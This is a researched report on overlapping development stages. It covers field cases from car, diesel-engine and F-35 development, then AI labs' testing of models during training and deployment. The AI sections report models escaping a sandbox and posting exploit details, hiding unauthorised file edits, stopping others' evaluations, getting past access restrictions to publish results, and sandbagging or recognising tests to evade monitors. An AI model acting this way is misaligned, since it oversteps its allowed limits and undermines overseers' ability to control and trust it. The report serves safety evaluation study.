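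## Field cases: car development, diesel engines and the F-35

Statistics on dozens of projects rarely show why a manager started a stage early or what people did when the information changed. Researchers and auditors can learn this by following a single organisation, although they cannot tell how typical that organisation is. They have studied a car maker, a diesel engine maker and the US government's F-35 fighter programme in this way.

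### One best guess or a range of options

For *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, Terwiesch spent four months at a German luxury carmaker. The researchers held about 100 interviews with 40 engineers and managers, and followed ten decisions about one new car's climate control system. In each case, someone had to start work that depended on information a colleague had not yet settled.

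An executive at the company compared designing a car with building a house. The kitchen planner can't wait until the walls are up, but a planner who starts from the architect's early drawings will probably have to plan the kitchen twice. The executive complained that the company's own "kitchen planners" still expected the same finished floor plans, only six months sooner.

The researchers describe preliminary information by its precision and its stability. *Precision* is how narrow a range of values the information leaves open. *Stability* is the chance that it will hold for the rest of the project. A traveller flying to Paris could tell a taxi driver to come at 14:34, which is precise but will probably change. "Between 12:00 and 18:00" is stable but too imprecise to be much use to the driver. Until the traveller knows more, precision and stability can each improve only at the expense of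 the other.

An engineer who has to report early can pass on a single best guess and revise it later ("iterative" coordination), or pass on a range of options and gradually narrow it ("set-based" coordination). A best guess lets the downstream team work on the whole task, but the team may have to redo some of it. If the team gets a range instead, it can avoid rework by doing only what suits every option, but it may run out of such work, which the researchers call "starvation". The team can keep busy by preparing for several options at once, which they call "duplication".

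The company used duplication for a device that stored the engine's heat to warm the car at the next start. Managers wanted to see how customers responded to an earlier model before deciding whether to include the device, and they would not know until about a year before launch. That was too late to rearrange the engine compartment, so the engineers designed two versions of the compartment, one with the device and one without. The extra work cost several million euros.

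Whether duplication saves money depends on how likely a change is and how much it would cost. If a second layout costs €3 million and a late switch would cost €20 million in redesign and lost sales, preparing both layouts is cheaper on average when the chance of a switch is above 15%.

The engineers could not use duplication for the control software, because its settings could combine in millions of ways. Instead, they made the settings easy to change by storing them in rewritable memory. This added three euros to the cost of each unit but allowed them to adjust the settings even after a customer had bought the car. Because the software had such low sensitivity to changes, they could work from a best guess and correct it whenever new test results arrived.

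A range is useful only if the team sending it knows which quantities matter. The designers of the air intake thought they needed only the outer shape of the engine, so the engine team gave them an outer boundary that the engine would stay inside. But this was the first air intake of its type, and noise, vibration, the order of assembly and access for maintenance also caused problems that nobody had allowed for. The set-based approach failed, so the designers revised their work repeatedly.

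The researchers call this kind of ignorance "ambiguity". A team facing ambiguity does not know what all the relevant quantities are, whereas under uncertainty it knows the quantities but not their values. They suggest that a team facing ambiguity may do better not to overlap stages at all. The sensitivity and change rates in the mathematical models do not help such a team, since nobody can estimate the effect of a quantity they have not thought of.

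### What a late change costs

The three parts of the air intake went through 18 formal changes after the engineers received their first precise information. One change, made after work on the production tools started, cost €190,000. The second change to another part cost €10,000.

Under the project manager's "10x-rule", the same change costs ten times as much in each successive phase. The first phase ends when work on the prototype tools starts, and the second when work on the production tools starts. Eighteen changes with different contents can't confirm a factor of exactly ten, but costs rose steeply over time for all three parts.

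In the overlap models of Loch and Terwiesch and of Lin, each change spoils a fixed share of the work done so far, so the rework it causes grows only in proportion to that work. The 10x-rule gives late changes much more weight, because a change costs ten times as much in each successive phase. Suppose a design goes through 100 changes, 90 in the first phase, nine in the second and one in the third. If a change costs €1,000 in the first phase, the totals for the three phases are €90,000, €90,000 and €100,000, so the single late change costs more than the 90 early ones. Under this rule, a design that settles quickly can still be expensive to build on if a few changes come late.

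Everyone affected by a change had to approve it, which took between ten days and a year and slowed the work further. The engineer responsible for the air intake had worked for more than a year from assumptions that colleagues had declared frozen. Many of the 18 changes then came from parts of the car that this engineer knew little about, and the stress led to a long sick leave. More experienced engineers accepted late rework as part of the job.

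The researchers did not measure how much of the company's total effort went into rework. Their estimates that rework can use up to half of engineering capacity and up to a third of a development budget come from a 1991 book by Clark and Fujimoto and a 1989 article by Soderberg. Both are upper limits, so they do not show what a typical project loses to rework.

### Why test results can surprise late

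Car designers can promise that an engine will fit within a set space because they decide its shape. Tahera and colleagues point out that test engineers cannot promise limits on a test result in this way, because a test reveals a value instead of refining it.

In their example, designers expect an engine to produce between 190 and 195 kilowatts at 2,200 revolutions a minute. They could narrow this range by further calculation before the test, but that wouldn't change the engine's real output. If the engine produces only 180 kilowatts, the narrower range was wrong. The designers need to know the deviation, the gap between the expected and measured values, because it determines how much they have to change.

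Tahera and colleagues studied a British maker of diesel engines and held 18 interviews with eight of its engineers between 2011 and 2014. The company divided each project into stages that ended in formal reviews on set dates. Tests often ran past these dates, but the next stage needed new prototypes, which suppliers took a long time to deliver. The engineers therefore had to redesign and order parts without the final test results.

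The tests were hard to speed up. A late prototype delayed the start of its test, which still had to run for its full number of hours. Several projects shared the same test equipment, so a test that overran could also delay another engine. The company had little control over the day a test started, which the overlap models treat as the manager's choice.

The most awkward case was an endurance test of the cylinder head and its gasket. The test rapidly heats and cools the engine's coolant in seven-minute cycles. Simulating a lifetime of use takes at least 8,500 cycles, or about 1,000 hours of running, and the engine stays on the test bed for 57 days. Sensors record its condition every day, but the engineers inspect the whole engine for wear, leaks and cracks only at the end.

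Engineers told Tahera and colleagues that the first 28 days of testing reveal little and that most of the fatigue appears in the second half. They cannot judge the engine's behaviour with much accuracy until the last week, and the final inspection may still produce unexpected results. They therefore advised against starting the redesign before day 28, and even then allowed for up to 14 days of rework.

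In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, this is slow evolution combined with high sensitivity, and in such cases they advise splitting the information or working in sequence. But the information is hard to split when the early results contain so little, and the suppliers' lead times ruled out waiting.

### Simulating the rest of the test

Tahera and colleagues propose running a computer simulation alongside the physical test. From day 28, the engineers would spend a week comparing its predictions with each day's measurements and adjusting it until the two agreed. Simulating the remaining 3,000 to 3,500 cycles would take about another day, so the redesign could start on day 36 with a forecast of the final result.

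This would save more work than time. As in the earlier calculation, a 56-day redesign that starts on day 28 and needs 14 days of rework finishes on day 98. Starting on day 36 gives an earlier finish only if the simulation cuts the rework to less than six days. With three days of rework, the team would finish on day 95, only three days sooner, but the redesign would take 59 days of work instead of 70. If the simulation did not reduce the rework, the team would finish on day 106, a week earlier than by working in sequence.

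Engineers would adjust the simulation to measurements taken before most of the damage appears, so a close match in the fifth week does not prove that the simulation will predict a crack in the eighth. The company's engineers thought the simulation would predict such damage, because they had run most of these tests for many years and knew how their engines wore out. They would have much less reason for confidence with a new kind of engine. Tahera and colleagues also warn that some parts, such as seals, may be too complex to simulate accurately or quickly enough.

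Two experienced engineers supplied the figures for this example, and a senior engineer at the company reviewed the method. Tahera and colleagues do not report a project that used the method, so the start on day 36 is an informed estimate.

Tahera and colleagues also simulated a series of engine tests in which later tests need results from earlier ones. They compared a sequential plan, in which each test waits for the one before, with an overlapped plan, in which a test can start using a prediction from a simulation and the team repeats it if the prediction is wrong. They ran each version 10,000 times with invented durations, so the results illustrate the method and do not measure the company's performance.

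| Plan | Average duration | Standard deviation | Runs finished within 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 28.9 days | 0.9 days | None |
| Overlapped, 50% likelihood of rework | 24.1 days | 3.1 days | 56% |
| Overlapped, 30% likelihood of rework | 23.0 days | 2.3 days | 73% |
| Overlapped, 20% likelihood of rework | 22.8 days | 2.0 days | 81% |

Overlapping the stages saves about five or six days on average but makes the finishing date harder to predict. The standard deviation of the duration is two to three times as large as when the stages run in sequence. At a 50% likelihood of rework, an overlapped run that is two standard deviations slower than average takes about 30 days, almost as long as a sequential run that is two standard deviations slower than its own average.

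Reducing the likelihood of rework from 50% to 20% shortens the average completion time by little more than a day, but raises the chance of finishing within 25 days from 56% to 81%. A company that has promised a delivery date may care more about the chance of finishing on time than about the average.

The table does not isolate the effect of overlap, because only the overlapped plan includes the simulations. Tahera and colleagues also left out the rework that repeating one test can cause in later tests, which makes overlap look better than it would be in practice.

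### Buying fighters before the flight tests ended

The US Department of Defense also relied on simulation when it planned the F-35, with much more at stake. Lockheed Martin builds this stealth fighter in three versions, for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy and for allied countries. Development began in October 2001, and the plan was to overlap it heavily with testing and production. The department bought its first two production aircraft in 2007, when pilots had completed less than 1% of the flight tests.

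The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly criticised the F-35 programme. In its 2009 report, *Joint Strike Fighter*, it noted that flight testing was to provide only 17% of the verification. Nobody had yet shown that other methods could replace so much flight testing.

The department had several reasons for its policy. In late 2011, a panel of its own experts reviewed the risks of overlap in the programme. According to their leaked report, quoted in Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?*, the department had expected the early aircraft to need only modest rework. The aviation news service FlightGlobal traced this expectation to confidence in new digital design and simulation tools. It also reported that overlap would let workers move straight from test aircraft to production aircraft, and that steadily rising output would help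 them become more efficient. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots* says overlap was meant to get weapons to the forces as quickly as possible.

Workers did become more efficient. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013), an Air Force jet delivered in May 2011 took about 149,000 hours of labour at Lockheed's plant, and one delivered in December 2012 took about 94,000. But workers gain this efficiency by building more aircraft, whenever production starts, so it is a good reason to avoid stopping and restarting a factory but a weaker reason to open it before the tests.

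GAO's figures from 2009 and 2013 show that the tests fell far behind the original plan. In the 2013 columns, the figures for years after 2012 are plans.

| Year | Aircraft bought, 2009 plan | Flight testing complete, 2009 plan | Aircraft bought, 2013 figures | Flight testing complete, 2013 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62 | 9% | 58 | 2% |
| 2011 | 132 | 34% | 90 | 9% |
| 2012 | 241 | 62% | 121 | 22% |
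| 2013 | 360 | 88% | 150 | 34% |
| 2014 | 506 | 100% | 179 | 54% |
| 2016 | – | – | 289 | 91% |

The department responded by buying fewer than half the aircraft it had planned for each year from 2011 to 2013. But it still expected to spend $57.8 billion on 289 aircraft before the flight tests ended, compared with GAO's 2009 figure of about $57 billion for 360 aircraft. Slowing production had barely changed the amount at risk because the tests would now take about three years longer.

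GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) reports that the department had signed contracts for 285 aircraft by the end of 2016, 217 for the US and 68 for other countries. At the time, GAO expected developmental flight testing to last until May 2018. The number of aircraft under contract would have been much higher if the department had not postponed the purchase of 931 aircraft between 2001 and 2007, and another 450 by 2012.

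### What the tests found

Durability tests on the ground produced some of the most serious findings. In November 2010, an aluminium bulkhead in the F-35B, the version that can land vertically, cracked after 1,500 hours of testing. Lockheed acknowledged a design error. Ten months later, testers found a crack in a different part of the F-35A, the Air Force's version, and further reviews identified weak spots in all three versions. Like the fault in the diesel engine's cylinder head, these faults took a long time under load to appear.

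None of the cracks required a major redesign of the whole aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. They were expensive because many aircraft already had the faulty parts. The 2011 panel found that problems were still emerging at a rate more typical of early design work, which undermined the assumption that the design was mature. It saw no reason to stop production, but recommended holding US orders at 30 aircraft a year until the design was proven.

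At the time, estimates of the eventual repair bill ranged from $440 million to $5.4 billion, depending on how many aircraft would need changes and how much each would cost. Vice Admiral David Venlet, who led the programme, said the amount "sucks the wind out of your lungs".

In 2013, GAO reported a forecast that correcting the aircraft on the first four production contracts would cost about $900 million, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 US aircraft. The next six contracts, which were to cover 231 more US aircraft, would add about $827 million, or about $3.6 million per aircraft. Later aircraft needed fewer repairs because the factory could include many of the corrections when building them.

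Inside Defense reports that the Defense Department's estimate of F-35 concurrency costs fell by nearly $1 billion between 2012 and 2014. It then began to rise slowly. Drew reports the next estimate as $1.69 billion, including $500 million for problems that the department expected but had not yet found. A year later the estimate was $1.76 billion. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B* gives a later total of $1.41 billion for the first 12 production lots, which was lower because fewer problems remained to be forecast.

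The $1.7 billion is only about 3% of the $57.8 billion that the department planned to spend before the flight tests ended. Considering repair costs alone, the overlap would have been worthwhile if it had brought the aircraft into service much sooner. Because the F-35 was late, the armed forces were spending about $8 billion to extend the life of older aircraft and buy new ones. Lockheed made a similar argument in 2011 against freezing production.

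### What the repair bill leaves out

The repair estimates do not include aircraft that nobody repairs, although these can do less than the armed forces had intended. In 2017, the head of the F-35 office was considering leaving 108 early aircraft as they were, because the money to upgrade them would have to come from the budget for new ones. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, called them "orphans" in *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?*.

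The estimates also leave out how early problems delayed later development. In 2017, GAO found that staff had repeatedly left their work on new software to fix earlier versions. The new software then reached the testers late and with its own problems. Engineers at Black's simulated manufacturer similarly neglected next year's products to rescue this year's. GAO estimated that a 12-month delay in testing would add more than $1.7 billion to development costs, about the cost of all the repairs.

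Some of the F-35's faults affected its pilots. The Air Force had to bar some of them from flying it because of their weight until the manufacturer could correct a problem with the ejection seat. The Air Force could protect them this way only because someone had found the fault.

The department planned to decide whether to approve full-rate production before resolving some critical deficiencies, although its policy was generally to resolve them first, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). Officials thought it reasonable to fix some of them while production continued. Delays to a simulator then held up the final tests. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reports that Lockheed was building more than 125 aircraft a year while the programme waited. The department approved full-rate production in March 2024, although the original plan had set approval for 2012.

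GAO blames much of the programme's added cost and delay on the overlap, and on key decisions the department made without knowing enough about the product. The evidence is strong for the repairs, because auditors can trace them to particular test findings. It is weaker for the 12-year delay, because the F-35 was also an unusually ambitious aircraft and no similar programme with separate stages exists for comparison.

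### The position in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon faced a similar choice when it upgraded the F-35. Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of new hardware and software, is the basis for a wider modernisation called Block 4. Lockheed fitted the new hardware to production aircraft before the software was ready. The Pentagon refused deliveries for a year, until July 2024, then began to accept jets with a cut-down version of the software (Defense One, 2025). GAO expected the first fully combat-capable aircraft with the upgrade in 2026, three years late.

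Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 in 2023, according to KERA News (2025). The Block 4 upgrade was expected in 2031, five years behind schedule and more than $6 billion over the original estimate. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported in 2026 that Lockheed had delivered six F-35Bs to the Marine Corps without radars because the new radar, also part of the upgrade, was late.

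By June 2026, the US had more than 800 F-35s. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the jets could perform at least one of their missions 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67% in fiscal 2021. They could perform all their missions only 25% of the time. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials attributed the latest fall partly to new jets that lacked working software, but also to corrosion and a shortage of parts. Overlap therefore explains only some of the decline.

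Outsiders now have less evidence about the F-35 programme. GAO completed its 2026 report on F-35 production, but the Pentagon blocked its release, which had not happened before in more than 20 years of annual reviews (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon says cuts to its testing office will save money, while critics expect expensive mistakes.

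### Why each organisation overlapped

The car maker chose to overlap its stages to launch its cars sooner, so its managers could vary the method from one part to another. They paid for two engine compartments because a late change there would have been ruinous, and for rewritable memory because changes were certain. They could also have held back work on the air intake until the engine was further along, but that might have delayed the launch.

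The diesel company had to overlap design and testing because long lead times prevented it from working sequentially and still meeting its delivery dates. A sequential schedule is therefore not a useful baseline for judging its early redesign. Tahera and colleagues accordingly treat less rework as the aim and any time saved as a bonus. Faster suppliers or spare test beds might help such a company more than a better formula for choosing the start date, because they would reduce how often it has to act on incomplete test results.

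The Defense Department first planned the F-35 program to save time and build efficiently, but later kept production going largely to protect what it had set up. By 2011, test findings had undercut its main reason for expecting little rework, but it now had a trained workforce, suppliers with orders to fill, and ageing fighters to replace. Pausing would have been much cheaper in 2007, when it had bought only two aircraft, but it had far less test evidence then to justify a pause.

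The department did change who paid for the rework in the fifth production contract, under which the government and Lockheed agreed to split equally the cost of known changes caused by the overlap. That gave Lockheed a financial reason to find faults before building them into more aircraft. Neither the car study nor the diesel study reports a comparable arrangement between the people who chose to start early and those who had to redo the work.

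## How AI developers test models that are still being trained

Companies that build advanced AI models overlap their stages in the same two ways as engineers. They test models before training is finished, and they start using models before testing is finished. The main public records of this are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and the tests they ran on it.

### From pretraining to release

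A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. The developer's staff may then use the model in their own work, a stage called *internal deployment*. Finally, the developer releases it to the public or to chosen partners.

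These stages overlap because developers save checkpoints during training, which people can test or use while training continues. Staff may therefore be working with one version of a model while colleagues train a later one. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of a virus if it refuses to discuss it.

Developers can run safety evaluations at any of these points. Automated tests are quick enough to run on successive checkpoints. Trials with human experts take longer, so a developer may run them only once. Some developers now also test a model before their staff can use it widely, and monitor it afterwards.

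### Which stage is upstream

The engineering terms apply to the two kinds of overlap as follows.

| | Testing an unfinished checkpoint | Using a model before its tests end |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream stage | Training | Safety evaluation |
| Downstream stage | Safety evaluation | Internal use, or training the next model |
| Preliminary information | The checkpoint | The results so far |
| Rework | Repeating the evaluation | Retraining, going back to an earlier checkpoint, or pausing |
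| Main risk | The result no longer fits the final model | People rely on a model with a fault that nobody has found |

When evaluators test an unfinished checkpoint, the cost of rework depends on the test. Repeating an automated test takes mostly computing time, so running it on every checkpoint adds little expense. Repeating a trial with expert biologists is much more expensive. It makes sense to run slow tests, such as expert trials, on one late checkpoint, then use quick automated tests to see whether the model has changed since.

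When people use a model before its tests end, rework may not be able to repair all the damage. A company can withdraw a faulty checkpoint, but it can't take back a confidential document that the model has posted on a public website. Withdrawing the checkpoint also doesn't remove the code it wrote. If the company has used the model's output as training data, the next model may already have learned from it.

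### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes both overlaps in unusual detail. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, before training had finished, and the company published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. Most of the published results are for the final checkpoint, but several important tests used earlier ones.

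| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of biological knowledge and skills | Several checkpoints, with the highest score reported |
| Expert testing and trials in biology | An earlier checkpoint without safeguards |
| Some outside tests of hacking and AI research | An early checkpoint |
| 24-hour check before wide internal use | The first version considered ready for staff |
| Main audit of the model's behaviour | The final checkpoint |

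The biology trials used an earlier checkpoint because they took longer. Anthropic relied on the automated tests to conclude that this checkpoint was about as capable as the final model in the ways that mattered. That conclusion depends on how well the tests measure differences in capability. If two versions both answer nearly every question correctly, one could still be more capable than the other.

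Testing an early checkpoint can make the final model look safer than it is, because the checkpoint may lack abilities that the model gains later. Early versions of Mythos Preview also behaved worse than the final one. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. When a researcher asked for one evaluation to be stopped, the model also stopped every similar evaluation that colleagues were running.

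Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved early versions. The company changed the training several times in response. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but Anthropic did not see it repeat the severe misbehaviour or the attempts at deception.

Testing only the early versions would therefore have made the final model look worse than it was. But it would have given an accurate picture of the model that staff and some outside pilot users were using at the time. A developer that deploys a checkpoint needs test results for that checkpoint, even if it plans to replace it within weeks.

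Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to defensive work. It also urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

### What a 24-hour check missed

Anthropic had let staff use checkpoints of earlier models as soon as they looked ready from tests during training. It added another step for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had improved so much. For 24 hours, the company let only a small group use the model and kept it out of the tools that let a model act inside company systems. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of coding requests from staff. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing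 goals of its own, and research leaders approved its wider use.

Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only after staff had begun to use the model under monitoring. In a later review, it found that the check had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions. Automated testers cannot easily imitate such sessions, and a small group of people could not create the variety of situations that the whole company would. The time limit also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

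Rare faults were harder to find. Even Anthropic's main behavioural audit of the final model, with 2,300 sessions, would have only about a 21% chance of finding a fault that appears in one session in 10,000. Testers can improve these odds by choosing situations in which the model is more likely to misbehave, but only if they know which situations those are.

Monitoring during training had already shown loosely similar behaviour, such as attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. Anthropic was concerned about this but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

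A longer check of the same kind might also have missed these faults, because the check's sessions did not resemble the ones that caused trouble. Anthropic found them through monitored internal use instead. Starting that use early let the company find them before the final model reached its partners, but it also exposed the company's own systems to them. A test that ran long sessions on isolated copies of those systems might have found the same faults more safely. Anthropic planned to repeat the 24-hour check for later models, rehearse it on earlier checkpoints, and run more tests inside the tools its staff use.

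Staff had a strong reason to start early. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Lin's rule for the starting day favours starting at once when each day saved is worth a lot. But staff would have lost less by waiting than the survey suggests, because they could have used the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic also estimated that research as a whole sped up less than twofold, partly because it depends on computing power as well as people's work.

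### From months of testing to days

OpenAI had already tested a near-final checkpoint of its o1 model for dangerous abilities, according to the system card it published in December 2024. It judged that the changes it made after that checkpoint were too small to affect the results.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A person who had tested OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the checkpoints it tested were practically the same as the models it released.

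OpenAI's reply does not settle the matter, because automation shortens tests whose questions are already known but may not shorten the search for an ability nobody has thought to look for. That may be why the GPT-4 testers needed two months.

By September 2026, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to go through alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI had tightened its controls after a security incident involving earlier models and the AI platform Hugging Face. It tightened them again when it realised that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and paused any work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

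OpenAI also wrote some of its evaluations after Astra's training had ended, so the training could not have prepared the model for those tests. In one of them, the model ran into a barrier, such as a refused request for access. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also dates from September. Its results are for the final checkpoints unless stated otherwise, though outside evaluators may receive other versions. Anthropic again found faults when it monitored internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper programs with the permission checks switched off.

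Companies had added checks of their own since 2025, but independent testers still seem to have had only days to test a model. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days, it had fast access to a checkpoint whose written reasoning it could read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra on long tasks, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

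### How quickly results settle

In the phone projects, most corrections came in the first few days, while the diesel engine's endurance test revealed little until its second half. Safety evaluations can follow either pattern.

Tests for dangerous abilities often take a long time to produce stable results because a model may need the right instructions, software and time to show what it can do. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities *elicitation*. OpenAI treats the results of such tests as lower bounds, since better prompts, further training or longer attempts might reveal more.

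One test of Astra shows how much the length of a test can affect its result. OpenAI's experts asked the model to break into a widely used web browser without guidance. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then discovered that the copy of the browser they had supplied lacked some of the usual security protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours.

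Test results also depend on the scaffold, the program that developers usually connect to a model so it can use tools and carry out long tasks. On one test of writing faster code, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic treated 200-fold as equivalent to eight hours of human work and 300-fold as equivalent to 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

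A score may also depend on how testers count refusals. In a quiz about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. It had refused to answer many of the questions or had answered them only partly. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies between the two, but a developer that has to decide whether a model exceeds the experts' level can't do so by running the same quiz again.

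Early positive results are more reliable than early negative ones, because elicitation can uncover an ability but cannot remove one. If a checkpoint breaks into a well-protected system on the first day, the developer can start strengthening its safeguards with little risk of wasted work. The developer learns much less if the checkpoint fails, so a company that starts using a model because early tests found nothing is relying on the kind of result most likely to change.

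Some early results turn out to be too high. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff thought Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's perfect score on one hacking test partly reflects knowledge of past vulnerabilities from its training. After failing to exploit the flaw in one task, Astra recalled a different one and used it instead.

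Errors in the tests also cause rework. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), although they could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and corrected the scores, but its earlier conclusions did not change. Overlap between design and testing did not cause this rework.

Running a test on unfinished checkpoints can expose such errors. In one OpenAI test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim checkpoints worked this out from a label in the test's software, which contained "single_true". This contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

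Judgements about a model's behaviour can take the longest to settle. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may respond differently if a conversation looks like a test, whereas a diesel engine on a test bed runs the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A longer test of the model will therefore not necessarily give a more accurate picture of how it behaves outside tests.

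Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words to measure how often Mythos Preview treated a session as a possible test. The method found signs of this in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. In one session, a simulated customer of an illegal online marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. The translation of its internal activity described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

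A model that recognises a test might have behaved just as well without recognising it. To investigate this, Anthropic took an early version of the model and weakened the internal patterns associated with being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Overall, it still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6. However, the researchers could weaken the patterns only slightly before the model began to produce strange output, so some of the recognition may have remained.

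In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and this rose to 51% when the model reasoned at greater length. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognized that it might be in a test and Apollo had so little time for testing.

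Running more test sessions may make an estimate of how often a model misbehaves more precise without moving it closer to the true rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real session in 1,000, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 40% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour in 0.6 sessions per 1,000. They should find about six cases in 10,000 sessions and about 600 in a million, which is the same rate. If the model recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05 per 1,000. This problem does not arise in Qian's model of phone testing, in which testers find a fixed share of the remaining faults with each extra day.

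A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked simulated outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. The number fell to two in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and OpenAI reports that the institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is less dangerous than these figures suggest. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

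Testers also have to consider *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. The experiment shows that OpenAI would probably miss sandbagging if it happened, but not that Astra does it without being told to.

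Developers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning still showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra was still flagged less often than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this suspicion, but the exclusion doesn't account for suspicions that a model doesn't voice.

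The simulation was good but not perfect. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation. Monitored use by staff has no such gap because the work is real, but staff have to rely on the model before the company knows what the monitoring will find.

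## AI development interrupted by late findings in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work because models had acted in ways the companies had not expected from their tests. Most of the detail comes from the companies, which said more about what they had stopped and changed than about what they had lost to the interruptions.

### OpenAI's long-running model, July

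In May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored what it did. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that this use had exposed failures the company's evaluations had missed.

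Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes succeeded. Many safety controls also check one action at a time, so they can allow every step of a session even when no one would have approved the outcome.

One of the failures happened during an internal evaluation based on a public competition, in which the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told the model to report its results only on the company's messaging system, but the competition's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

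OpenAI paused access to the model. It did not say for how long, but access had been back for several weeks by 20 July. During the pause, its staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

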